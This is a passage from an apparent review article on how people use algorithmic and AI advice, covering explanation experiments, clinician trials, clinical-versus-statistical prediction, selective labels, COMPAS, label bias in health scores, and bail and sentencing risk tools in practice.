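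Two further experiments had 20 students in each group and used AI answers that were right on six out of ten questions. One used the visual puzzles and the other used logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. In the table, agreement is how often students accepted a correct AI answer, and recovery is how often they rejected a wrong one and found the right answer themselves. Accuracy is 0.6 times agreement plus 0.4 times recovery.

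| Task and support | Agreement | Recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles, language model's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Visual puzzles, probability of each answer | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Logic questions, AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic questions, language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Logic questions, expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
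| Logic questions, probability of each answer | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the visual puzzles, students who read an explanation recovered from fewer than half as many errors as students who saw probabilities. According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), the first version of the paper was titled "The Persuasion Paradox" and argued that fluent explanations systematically raise confidence and reliance. The more cautious revision of August 2026 reports that the differences in recovery between the four kinds of AI support narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .055). With 20 students per group and no advance calculation of how many were needed, the study can neither establish the effect nor rule it out. The two groups in the table also saw answers from different AI models, and one model's mistakes may have been easier to spot.

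Even if the difference is real, explanations wouldn't be worse in general. Compared with the probability group, the explanation group gained 8.4 points of agreement and lost 21.3 points of recovery. If those rates stayed the same with a better AI, the explanation group would overtake the probability group once the AI was right about 72% of the time. A hospital that cares mainly about rare, serious errors might still prefer the probabilities.

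Explanations clearly helped on the logic questions. Students who read the language model's explanations accepted more of its correct answers and corrected more of its wrong ones than any other group, and they were the only group to score higher than the AI, which got 60% right. They still left more than half of its mistakes uncorrected. Probabilities helped little on these questions, perhaps because the AI often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer.

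Cohen and colleagues suggest that the contrast may arise because people can check an explanation of a logic question against the question's text, but have to translate a verbal description of a visual pattern back into shapes. They also changed the AI model and the style of explanation between the tasks, which could have contributed to the contrast. SmarterArticles describes earlier experiments by Helena Vasconcelos and others, with 731 people, that fit the same account. People's overreliance varied with the difficulty of the task and of the explanation, and with the money at stake, as if they were weighing whether checking was worth the effort.

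When an AI's advice is hard to check, extra information may simply make people agree with it more often. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model led people to rely more on its predictions but did not make them more accurate, because reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that assessed both photographs and technical specifications. Some participants could see the two assessments separately. They followed the advice more often when the assessments agreed, but when the assessments disagreed, they behaved as if they hadn't seen them. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed,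 so agreement was no reason for extra trust. In ordinary use, agreement between two sources often is a reason for extra trust, so participants may have been following a habit that is sensible outside the experiment.

### Trials with doctors

Professionals might use explanations better than students or online workers, because they know enough to judge them. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases with or without help from GPT-4. Radiologists who read its step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without help and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw little more than a diagnosis. A list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification, did not significantly improve accuracy.

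Part of the advantage came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where it was either right in every format or wrong in every format, the step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect, though this restriction also removed cases where the advice mattered most. The reasoning still had an advantage in a separate analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's correctness.

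Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists catch errors, but their figures barely support this. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice about 30% of the time, whether they had read the reasoning or only a diagnosis. When they saw the list of five diagnoses, they followed the wrong leading one 80% of the time. Seeing alternatives seems to have made the leading diagnosis more convincing rather than less.

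Highlighted images have not done much better. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Seeing the AI's prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a map of the regions that influenced the prediction raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain. But another review, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), reports a study in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. The review also found overreliance in some studies, particularly where explanations were very reassuring or clinicians were short of time.

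### Contesting a decision

In all of these experiments, people received advice about somebody or something else. Nobody played the defendant, the student or the patient, so the results provide little evidence on whether a readable model helps people contest a decision. Unlike a judge, a defendant's lawyer already suspects that the score is too high, has a reason to spend hours on one case, and needs to find a wrong entry and show what correcting it would change. These differences make information overload less of a danger for the lawyer.

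The closest evidence is that people could predict the output of a visible two-input formula better than that of a black box. A lawyer needs the same skill to tell which corrections would lower a score. However, Bell and colleagues found that people who saw a decision tree or a linear formula were no better at predicting its output. Their participants spent only about ten minutes on the whole survey and had nothing at stake in their answers.

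A direct test would be easy to design. Researchers could plant errors in case files, give some lawyers the four-line bail card and others a forest of 500 trees with a post-hoc explanation, and count how many of the errors affecting the score each group found. A third group would get the forest and permission to rerun it on a corrected file. If this group found as many of those errors as the group with the card, a court could meet the defense's needs by giving it access to the model, even if nobody could read the model.

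## Human and algorithmic decisions compared on past cases

Researchers can take decisions that professionals have already made and work out what a formula would have predicted from the same files. Psychologists have done this for about a century, mostly with parole, diagnosis and college grades. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, count about 20 such comparisons by 1954, when Meehl reviewed them in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. The formula did at least as well as the professionals in every one.

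### Formulas against professionals

The oldest comparison used the Burgess parole score of 1928. Burgess counted 21 factors for 3,000 parolees from three Illinois prisons. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports that only one of the 68 men with at least 16 favorable factors offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Prison psychiatrists who also judged the parolees were slightly better than the score at predicting success but much worse at predicting failure, and they left many cases undecided.

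Later comparisons often gave the professionals an advantage. In 1943, Sarbin compared college counselors with an equation that predicted first-year grades from a test score and the high school record. The counselors had both, plus more tests, a personality inventory, an eight-page form and an interview. They predicted women's grades as well as the equation did, and men's grades less well. In 1941, Wittman compared psychiatrists with a 30-item scale that predicted how 343 schizophrenic patients would respond to electroshock. The scale put about 81% of the patients in the correct outcome category out of five, while the psychiatrists did so for about 45%. Many of the scale's items were psychiatrists' impressions, so it did better partly by adding up their own observations.

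In 2000, Grove and several colleagues published a meta-analysis of 136 studies that compared professionals' predictions about health and human behavior with those of a formula. They counted a difference in accuracy as decisive if it was at least as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. The formula did better in 64 studies, the professionals did better in 8, and the other 64 were about even. The formula never had more information than the professionals, and in most studies it had less. The researchers looked for a field in which professionals reliably do better, but the eight studies that favored them had nothing obvious in common. Grove and Meehl attribute those eight results to chance and to the professionals' extra information.

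Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), showed that a formula doesn't need good weights. He and Bernard Corrigan took five prediction tasks, put the inputs on a common scale, made each one count in the sensible direction, and tried several ways of weighting them. The table gives correlations between predictions and outcomes, where 0 is useless and 1 is perfect. The "model of the judge" is a linear formula fitted to a person's own predictions, and the last column shows how well regression weights predicted cases not used to set them.

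| Task | Person | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Value of drawn ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

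A formula that imitates a person beats that person in every row because it applies the person's usual policy to every case, while the person is sometimes tired or distracted. Random weights do about as well as the imitation, which suggests that the experts' weights contained little knowledge beyond whether each input should raise or lower the prediction. Equal weights beat regression on three of the four tasks that have figures for both, because regression estimates its weights from a small sample and picks up chance patterns in it.

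Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing and coding information and bad at combining it. In one study he describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded what they saw and rated the overall severity. The ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a regression on the doctors' codes predicted survival.

He knew of one published exception. In it, loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt and were right 74% of the time, while the formulas that imitated them were right 72%. Lewis Goldberg rescaled some very skewed financial ratios and reanalyzed the data, and 72% of the formulas then beat the officers they imitated. The ratio of assets to liabilities, used alone, was right 80% of the time.

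A clerk could check nearly all the winning formulas in this literature. In the meta-analysis, weighted linear formulas gave the best results. Once Grove and Meehl left out one very large study, formulas that let one input change the effect of another had an advantage of only about two percentage points. These results support formulas over unaided judgment but give little support to opaque models. A hospital that cites Meehl to justify a neural network still has to show that the network predicts more accurately than a weighted sum.

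Recent medical evidence is also less one-sided. *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination* (2024) reviewed 41 studies that compared doctors with models at predicting patient outcomes. The median AUROC was 0.73 for the models and 0.71 for the doctors. Of 124 direct comparisons, 58 found no significant difference, 31 favored the models and 35 favored the doctors. The models were better calibrated in the four studies that compared calibration, so doctors may be able to rank patients by risk without accurately estimating how high each patient's risk is. The reviewers rated 39 of the 41 studies as having a high risk of bias, so the similarity in performance is uncertain, but the review still undermines the assumption that formulas outperform people in every field.

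### Why averages favor a formula

Recht argues that formulas win almost by definition once everybody agrees to score predictions by their average. A common measure of error, the Brier score, squares the difference between the predicted chance of an event and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If 30 of 100 defendants with identical files will miss a hearing, predicting a 30% chance for everyone gives an average error of 0.21, the lowest possible for any single prediction. A judge who predicts 10% for half of them and 50% for the other half, for reasons unrelated to the outcome, is right on average but has an average error of 0.25.

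The judge can beat the formula only by knowing something that is missing from the file. If the judge could identify with certainty 10 of the 30 people who will miss court, and gave everyone else the correct average, the error would fall to about 0.16. Meehl gave the example of a professor who goes to the movies on nine Fridays out of ten but has just broken his leg. He accepted that experts sometimes notice such things, but replied that we can count how often they are right when they call a case different, and ignore them if their record is poor.

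Recht calls the game rigged because it admits only questions with a few possible answers and data that a machine can read. That explains why formulas do well when both sides have the same facts, but not why they also did well in the many studies where the professionals had more facts, as Sarbin's counselors did. In those studies, the exceptions that experts noticed must have been too rare, or their false alarms too common, to make up for their inconsistency. Recht also objects that a judge or a family doctor may pursue benefits that the score leaves out, and that a patient cares more about their own outcome than about the average. This objection is harder to answer by counting results.

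### The outcomes that nobody sees

Selection can make both people and formulas look more or less accurate than they are. The ratings of Dawes's admissions committee had only a 0.19 correlation with later faculty ratings, but the faculty could rate only students whom the committee had admitted. Most of the applicants the committee rated poorly never enrolled, so nobody could check whether it was right about them. The comparison also covered only 23 of the 111 students because the committee had changed its rating scale.

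This is the selective labels problem, which an example with ten invented defendants can illustrate. A judge released six and jailed four. Following a risk score would also have meant releasing six, but not all the same people.

| Defendants | Judge | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | Release | Release | Attended |
| 4 | Release | Jail | Attended |
| 5 | Release | Jail | Missed a hearing |
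| 6 | Release | Release | Missed a hearing |
| 7 and 8 | Jail | Release | Unknown |
| 9 and 10 | Jail | Jail | Unknown |

Two of the six defendants the judge released missed a hearing. Under the score, defendant 6 would have missed one, and defendants 7 and 8 might have. That makes one, two or three in total, so we can't tell from the records whether the score does better than the judge. Defendants 9 and 10 don't affect the comparison because they would have been jailed either way.

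D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, sets out a formula by Ben-Michael and colleagues for how wide this uncertainty is. Let ℓ be the cost of jailing somebody who would have attended, as a multiple of the cost of releasing somebody who misses a hearing. Without further assumptions, the range of possible differences between judge and score has a width of

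(1 + ℓ) × Pr(the judge jails and the score releases).

Here that probability is 2 in 10. If the two mistakes are equally bad, ℓ is 1 and the width is 0.4 per defendant, or four mistakes among the ten defendants. At the extremes, the judge made two more mistakes than the score if defendants 7 and 8 would both have attended, and two fewer if both would have missed a hearing.

Past cases leave the outcome unknown only when the score is more lenient than the judge. When the score is stricter, the court already knows what happened to the people the score would have jailed, because the judge released them. D'Amour had the same problem as a graduate student working on small loans. He could check the borrowers whom loan officers had approved and the software would have refused, but he had no repayment records for people whom only the software would have approved.

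Defendants 7 and 8 might not have behaved like released defendants with similar files. The judge may have jailed defendant 7 because he said in court that he was leaving the state. If the file doesn't record this, a comparison that assumes he would have behaved like the released defendants would wrongly count his release as a success for the score, when he would have disappeared.

### Bail decisions in New York

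*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) relies less on that shortcut by using differences between judges. In New York City, the judge a defendant sees depends largely on who is on duty, so strict and lenient judges see similar people. Suppose a lenient judge releases eight of ten defendants, and three of the eight miss a hearing. A strict judge releases six of another ten, and two miss a hearing. The researchers can let an algorithm pick the two riskiest of the lenient judge's eight and count them as jailed. If both are among the three who missed a hearing, only one of the remaining six did. The algorithm then matches the strict judge's release rate with one missed hearing instead of two, and the comparison uses only observed outcomes.

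This tests a lenient judge followed by an algorithm, not an algorithm alone, because the algorithm never receives the two people the lenient judge jailed. The comparison also depends on the lenient judge being no better than the strict one at spotting risks that aren't in the file.

The algorithm used boosted trees to predict missed hearings, which the researchers counted as crime because New York law required judges to consider only flight risk. They estimated that the algorithm could reduce this crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. Those figures cover all defendants, so they still depend on assumptions about the people whom every judge would have jailed. The comparison of lenient and strict judges needed fewer assumptions and also favored the algorithm.

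Much of the judges' loss came from the most dangerous cases. They released about half of the 1% of defendants whom the algorithm considered riskiest, and more than half of those released missed a hearing. The researchers also fitted a model to the judges' own decisions, as Dawes had done with his experts, and this model, like his, did better than the people it was based on. Inconsistency therefore explains part of the judges' worse performance too.

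The estimates held up when the researchers added conditions on race. When they required equal release rates across racial groups, the estimated reduction in crime was still about 23%, so a court could have reduced both missed hearings and the racial gap in jailing.

A judge could object that preventing missed hearings isn't the only goal. She may jail a man who will certainly attend because she fears he will hurt his wife, or release a likely absentee because nobody else can look after his children. An algorithm that predicts only missed hearings will then seem better than she is at a task she wasn't trying to do. The researchers tested part of this objection by looking at other outcomes. Rearrests, including those for violent crimes, also fell under the algorithm's choices. They could not test for aims that aren't recorded, such as keeping a family together. New York's law gives some reason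 to disregard those aims, but a judge who wants to pursue them may think the law too narrow.

An algorithm's average advantage over judges also doesn't mean that every judge predicts badly. UChicago Crime Lab (2024), in a report on New York, says a judge makes a systematic prediction mistake by misjudging the risk of a group of defendants who share recorded characteristics. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) shows when such mistakes can be distinguished from a judge's unusual aims or private information. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* quotes Rambachan's estimate that at least 20% of New York City judges make these mistakes. Many of the other judges may make them too, but the evidence doesn't establish that they do.

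None of these estimates shows that a court needs boosted trees. Jung and colleagues' two-fact rule also outperformed most judges, though that result comes from a different city and relies on stronger assumptions about what the judges knew. A fair test would evaluate the two-fact rule using the New York comparison of lenient and strict judges.

### Predicting who will reoffend

COMPAS, a commercial score with an unpublished formula, has become the standard test case for these disputes. *Psychological AI* reports that American courts have consulted it for more than a million defendants. The news organization ProPublica obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and in 2016 compared them with those people's arrests in the two years after they were scored. The table gives the main figures, with a medium or high score counted as a flag.

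| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged, among those who did not reoffend | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Not flagged, among those who reoffended | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Reoffended, among those flagged | 63% | 59% |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 67% |

ProPublica relied on the second and third rows, and the maker of COMPAS relied on the fourth. The errors matter because a flag can lead to high bail, detention or a longer sentence, as the Center for Court Innovation's *Beyond the Algorithm* (2019) notes. Which row a court should care about can't be determined from Chouldechova's equation.

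The answer depends partly on whose position one takes. A judge looking at a flagged defendant wants to know how likely he is to reoffend, which the fourth row shows. A defendant who won't reoffend wants to know his chance of being flagged anyway, which the second row shows. If a court raised the cutoff for black defendants until the second row was equal, it would treat two people with the same estimated risk differently because of race. If it leaves the cutoff alone, a larger share of black defendants who won't reoffend will be flagged. The records also count arrests, not crimes. If police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, some of the difference in the first row comes from policing, and a score that fits the arrest records equally well for both groups may still overstate black defendants' risk.

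Rudin objects to a different part of ProPublica's work. ProPublica fitted a linear model of the scores that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depends on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. But COMPAS appears to be nonlinear, so the race term may only have compensated for the linear model's poor fit. This is a good objection to ProPublica's conclusion, but it doesn't affect the table, because counting errors doesn't require a theory of how the score works.

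In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), Dressel and Farid tested how well people with no training could predict reoffending. They gave online workers short descriptions of 1,000 Broward County defendants, with facts such as age, sex, the charge and earlier convictions. Each worker judged 50 defendants and learned after each one whether the answer was right. The workers averaged 62% correct, and the majority vote of the 20 people who judged each defendant was right 67% of the time. COMPAS was right 65% of the time on the same defendants. A formula that used only age and the number of earlier convictions also reached 67%.

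Like COMPAS, the workers wrongly flagged black defendants more often than white ones, even though they weren't told anyone's race. They flagged 37% of the black defendants who did not reoffend and 27% of the white ones, compared with 40% and 25% for COMPAS. The workers and COMPAS were using the same facts about age and criminal history, which differ by race in the records, so replacing one with the other would hardly have changed the racial disparity in errors.

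However, the workers got immediate feedback, which judges don't, and this let them learn how common reoffending was and adjust their predictions. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment under the same conditions and got nearly the same result. They also tested three other datasets, and algorithms beat people on all of them. The gap was especially large when people received no immediate feedback, and algorithms also did better when the descriptions contained more risk factors. A judge may hear nothing for years about whether a defendant reoffended, and receives a thick file instead of a short paragraph. Dressel and Farid's result is therefore a poor guide to how judges compare with scores, though it still counts against COMPAS, which did no better than a formula with two inputs.

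Rudin makes the same point with a list of rules that the CORELS program found in the Florida data. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offenses, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. It is as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 inputs. If staff mistype 1% of the entries, about 73% of the COMPAS forms will contain at least one error, whereas a defendant can check the three rules from memory. The rules also show a difference in treatment that many people would dispute, since they predict an arrest for a 19-year-old man with a clean record but not for a woman of the same age and record.

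Courts therefore don't have to choose between an opaque score and an unexplained human judgment when predicting reoffending. The opaque score is no more accurate than a rule that everybody can read, so a court that wants to improve on its judges can use the rule instead. All of these methods have low accuracy, however. If about 65% is close to the best that anyone can do from such files, about a third of the predictions will be wrong whether or not people understand them.

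### Bias in the records

An algorithm can be accurate at predicting the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial score that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The score predicted next year's medical costs, which its makers treated as a measure of need. But the health system spends less on black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because they have less access to care. At the threshold for automatic enrollment, black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Removing the disparity would have raised the black share of automatically enrolled patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

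The algorithm did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so it would have passed the usual accuracy checks. Reading it might not have revealed the problem either, because a scorecard that predicted costs would have had the same fault, and every line on it could have looked sensible. The researchers found the problem by comparing the scores with a second measure of need, the patients' illnesses. When they and the manufacturer changed the target to combine costs with health, the bias fell by 84%, so in this case knowing what the model predicted was more useful than knowing how it made its predictions.

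*The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* warns that such faults in the recorded outcome can't be detected from observational data alone, because a gap between groups may be real or may come from the labels. Comparison with another outcome can sometimes help, as it did for Obermeyer and colleagues. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* asks publishers of health data to identify labels that carry this risk, such as cost used as a stand-in for need.

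When a label is faulty, extra information can make a model worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) considers the common belief that additional inputs can only improve a prediction. If police patrol one neighborhood heavily, living there raises the chance of arrest even if the residents commit no more crime than other people. Adding the neighborhood to the model improves its predictions of arrests but can worsen its predictions of crime. On a benchmark that uses arrests, the model would score higher even if it predicted crime less accurately, and a flexible opaque model is well suited to picking up such patterns.

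Judges also have biases, and selective labels make these hard to measure too. If judges release white defendants at a higher rate than black defendants, the gap could reflect real differences in risk, but nobody observes what jailed defendants would have done if released. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) again used the near-random assignment of New York judges. Very lenient judges release almost everyone, which reveals how nearly all their defendants behave. The researchers therefore extended the trend from strict to lenient judges to estimate each group's average risk if a judge released them all. Two thirds of the gap in release rates remained when they compared black and white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. They found signs of both racial bias and statistical discrimination, in which a judge uses race to predict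 risk.

In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (2021), the same three economists applied their method to an algorithm and found that it also discriminated against black defendants, although its training data did not include race. We therefore can't assume that either replacing judges or keeping them would remove the problem. A court would need to measure the racial disparity under both the judge and the algorithm at the same release rate. It could then choose the option with the smaller disparity or try to correct the larger one.

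### Language models and doctors on the same cases

Language models can now use written clinical notes, which Meehl's formulas could not. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2025), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, tested an OpenAI reasoning model and two experienced doctors on the records of real emergency patients at a Boston hospital. The model's diagnoses were more often right than either doctor's, and its lead was greatest at triage, when the records contained the least information. This differs from the older evidence because the task called for an open list of possible diagnoses, which a weighted sum cannot produce and which Meehl left to clinicians.

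However, the doctors worked from text, which a language model handles best. In the emergency room they would also have seen the patient's color, heard the breathing and asked more questions. Other doctors had written the notes, so the model's input already reflected some of the human skill in choosing what to record, which Dawes considered the experts' real strength.

A more accurate model may still treat people unequally. In *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on 1,000 emergency cases. They changed only the description of the patient, such as race, income or housing, and used doctors' judgments as a baseline. The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients described as black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended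 mental health assessments about six or seven times as often as the doctors considered appropriate. They also recommended advanced scans more often for patients described as rich.

Those results show that the models departed from good care, not that they were more biased than doctors. The baseline is the treatment a case requires, and doctors in a busy ward may not meet that standard either. To compare the two, researchers would have to give doctors the same cases with the same changes of description and measure how much their decisions changed. Doctors who suspect the purpose of the test may also take more care than usual, whereas a hospital can run a language model on thousands of altered records at little cost.

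### Decisions that nobody carried out

People decide what goes into all these records. Police choose whom to arrest, judges choose whose behavior can be observed, and doctors choose which tests to order. When researchers train and score an algorithm on such records, an error that people make consistently can count as a correct prediction. The same problem affects human scores. In Wittman's study, therapy staff at the psychiatrists' own institution rated the recoveries that the psychiatrists had predicted, which probably made the psychiatrists seem more accurate than they were.

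The comparisons also assume that a person's outcome depends on the decision and not on who made it, which D'Amour lists among the conditions for evaluating a score. This assumption is reasonable for many loans, but a defendant might take a court date more seriously after a judge has explained in person why he is being released. Using a score can also change the conditions it was trained on, for example if police start watching released people with high scores more closely. Past records also become outdated. Recht notes that technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems, while medical risk scores may stay the same for decades after losing their accuracy.

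The New York simulation did not affect any actual defendants. Its estimate of up to 41.9% less jailing assumes that judges always follow the algorithm, but in practice judges who receive scores often overrule them. If a judge followed the score only when it recommended jail, the same accurate predictions would increase jailing.

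## Results from algorithms in actual use

In 2011 Kentucky passed a law that required judges to consider a risk score whenever they set bail. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), the economist Megan Stevenson studied the law's effects in more than a million criminal cases. Judges changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants who went free before trial rose only slightly, and the change faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed hearings and pretrial crime also rose. Racial disparities in detention stayed about the same once she accounted for regional trends. These results were much worse than those of the New York simulation, in which an algorithm cut jailing by two fifths without increasing crime.

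Judges respond to algorithmic recommendations, at least in close cases. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in Kentucky to compare bail cases with and without an explicit recommendation. A recommendation to be lenient increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40% in marginal cases. Albright suggests this is because judges who follow a recommendation can put some of the blame on it if a released defendant commits a crime. If so, a recommendation can change decisions even when it gives the judge no new information about the defendant.

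### Sentencing in Virginia

In the early 2000s Virginia added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines for nonviolent felonies and sex offenses. The guidelines recommended keeping nonviolent offenders with low scores out of jail and prison, and raised the top of the recommended sentencing range for sex offenders with high scores. Judges could ignore the recommendations in both kinds of case.

Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, first tested whether risk scores influenced judges' sentences. They compared nonviolent defendants just below the cutoff for recommending diversion with those just above it, who were nearly alike except for the recommendation. Defendants just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The scores therefore affected sentencing, but judges diverted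 fewer than half of the defendants recommended for diversion.

Stevenson and Doleac estimated the policy's net effect by comparing how sentences changed for offenders covered by the scores and for those who weren't. For nonviolent offenders, overall incarceration and sentence length hardly changed. Judges had apparently shifted prison time from low scorers to high scorers. If the score gave judges new information about risk, this shift should have reduced crime. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence of a reduction, and judges seemed to use the score less over time. When the researchers published the study in 2024, they again reported no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration.

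The researchers looked into several reasons for this. One was that prison might make high-risk people more likely to offend later, cancelling the benefit of locking them up, but the data suggested the opposite for up to seven years after sentencing. Another was that reoffending is hard to predict. Even the researchers' own model explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending, although it could still sort many defendants by risk.

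The best-supported explanation is that judges had other aims. Young people reoffend more, so they get high scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. After Virginia adopted the score, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to that of older defendants. It would have risen by 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. By being lenient with young defendants, judges gave up much of the crime reduction the score could have brought.

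Stevenson and Doleac suspect that earlier research, including the New York simulation, overestimated judges' errors because it counted this kind of deliberate leniency as bad prediction.

The researchers found no evidence that the score changed racial disparities across the state, though they couldn't rule out a moderate increase in sentence length for black defendants. Disparities did grow in the courts where judges followed the score most closely, both because black defendants had higher scores on average and because judges were more lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with black defendants who had the same scores. Auditing the formula could not have revealed the second cause, which lay in how judges used the score.

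Sex offenders' sentences in Virginia fell on average, although the state intended to lengthen them and its rules authorized only longer sentences. High scorers did get longer sentences, but judges' greater leniency with low scorers outweighed this. In interviews, many judges said that releasing someone who reoffends harms a judge more than locking up someone who wouldn't have reoffended. A low score may have protected judges from criticism if the offender reoffended, much as Albright suggests for Kentucky.

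### The Dane County trial

The Kentucky and Virginia studies had to separate the effect of the score from the effects of everything else that changed. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers ran a randomized trial of the Public Safety Assessment, the points card from the bail example. The judge saw its results in a randomly chosen set of cases and decided the others without it. In each case, the judge chose between cash bail and release on a signature with no deposit.

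Random assignment also gets around part of the selective labels problem. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Per 100 defendants | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released on a signature, attended | 56 | 58 |
| Released on a signature, missed a hearing | 14 | 12 |
| Cash bail | 30 | 30 |

Nobody knows how many of the 30 defendants with cash bail would have attended court if released on a signature alone. But random assignment makes the two groups alike, so on average both contain the same number of people who would have. If the judge with the score released two more of those people, two fewer had to post bail. The score therefore prevented two wrong releases and two unnecessary bail orders, whatever the total is. This reasoning assumes that showing the judge a score affects defendants only through the judge's decision. It also can't be used to evaluate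 a court that follows the score alone, because that court would release some people whom the judge did not.

Imai and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, analyzed preliminary data from the trial and found that the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. They found hints that the score made decisions more lenient for women at every level of risk and stricter for men rated as risky, which would widen an existing gap between the sexes. They found no substantial effect on racial differences. They calculated that the tool's recommendations might be needlessly severe unless a county puts a very high priority on preventing missed hearings and new crimes.

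A later analysis, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael et al., 2024), compared the judge alone, the judge with the score, and the score alone. The score did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, and following its recommendations automatically would generally have led to worse decisions than the judge's. The judge went against the recommendations in slightly more than 30% of cases. Anyone can read the scorecard, so readability was evidently not enough to make its advice useful. The trial covered only one county and one tool, so it is a poor guide to what a more accurate score would do.

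Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the literature and concluded that algorithmic tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### Judges who overrule the algorithm

A judge who overrides an algorithm may have noticed something in court or may be guessing badly. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, developed a way to distinguish the two in bail decisions despite the selective labels problem. They studied one American city, using data from October 2016 onward. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% were both more accurate and fairer than the algorithm.

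This result can be consistent with the one from Dane County, where the judge did better than the tool, because a tool can rank defendants well and still come with recommendations that are too strict. Somebody has to decide how high a score justifies bail, so whether the algorithm beats the judge may depend a lot on the threshold a county picked. The places, tools and judges also differed.

A court would naturally respond to the 90% figure by restricting overrides and to the 10% by leaving the good judges alone, but it would need to know which judges those are. A judge's record at overriding builds up slowly, and after a few dozen cases some judges will look skilled by luck.

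Even a judge who follows the advice may do so for reasons unrelated to its quality. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), the same three economists found that just before a reelection vote, judges were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterward, and pretrial misconduct hardly changed.

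### Mammograms in Sweden

The mammography software in the Swedish MASAI trial is far harder to interpret than a bail card. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes it as a convolutional neural network, a type of model often used to analyze images. The trial compared it with the existing routine, in which two radiologists read every mammogram.

The software scores each exam from 1 to 10. One radiologist read exams that scored 1 to 9, and two read exams that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The radiologists also had the software's output to help them. Women in the other group got the standard double reading.

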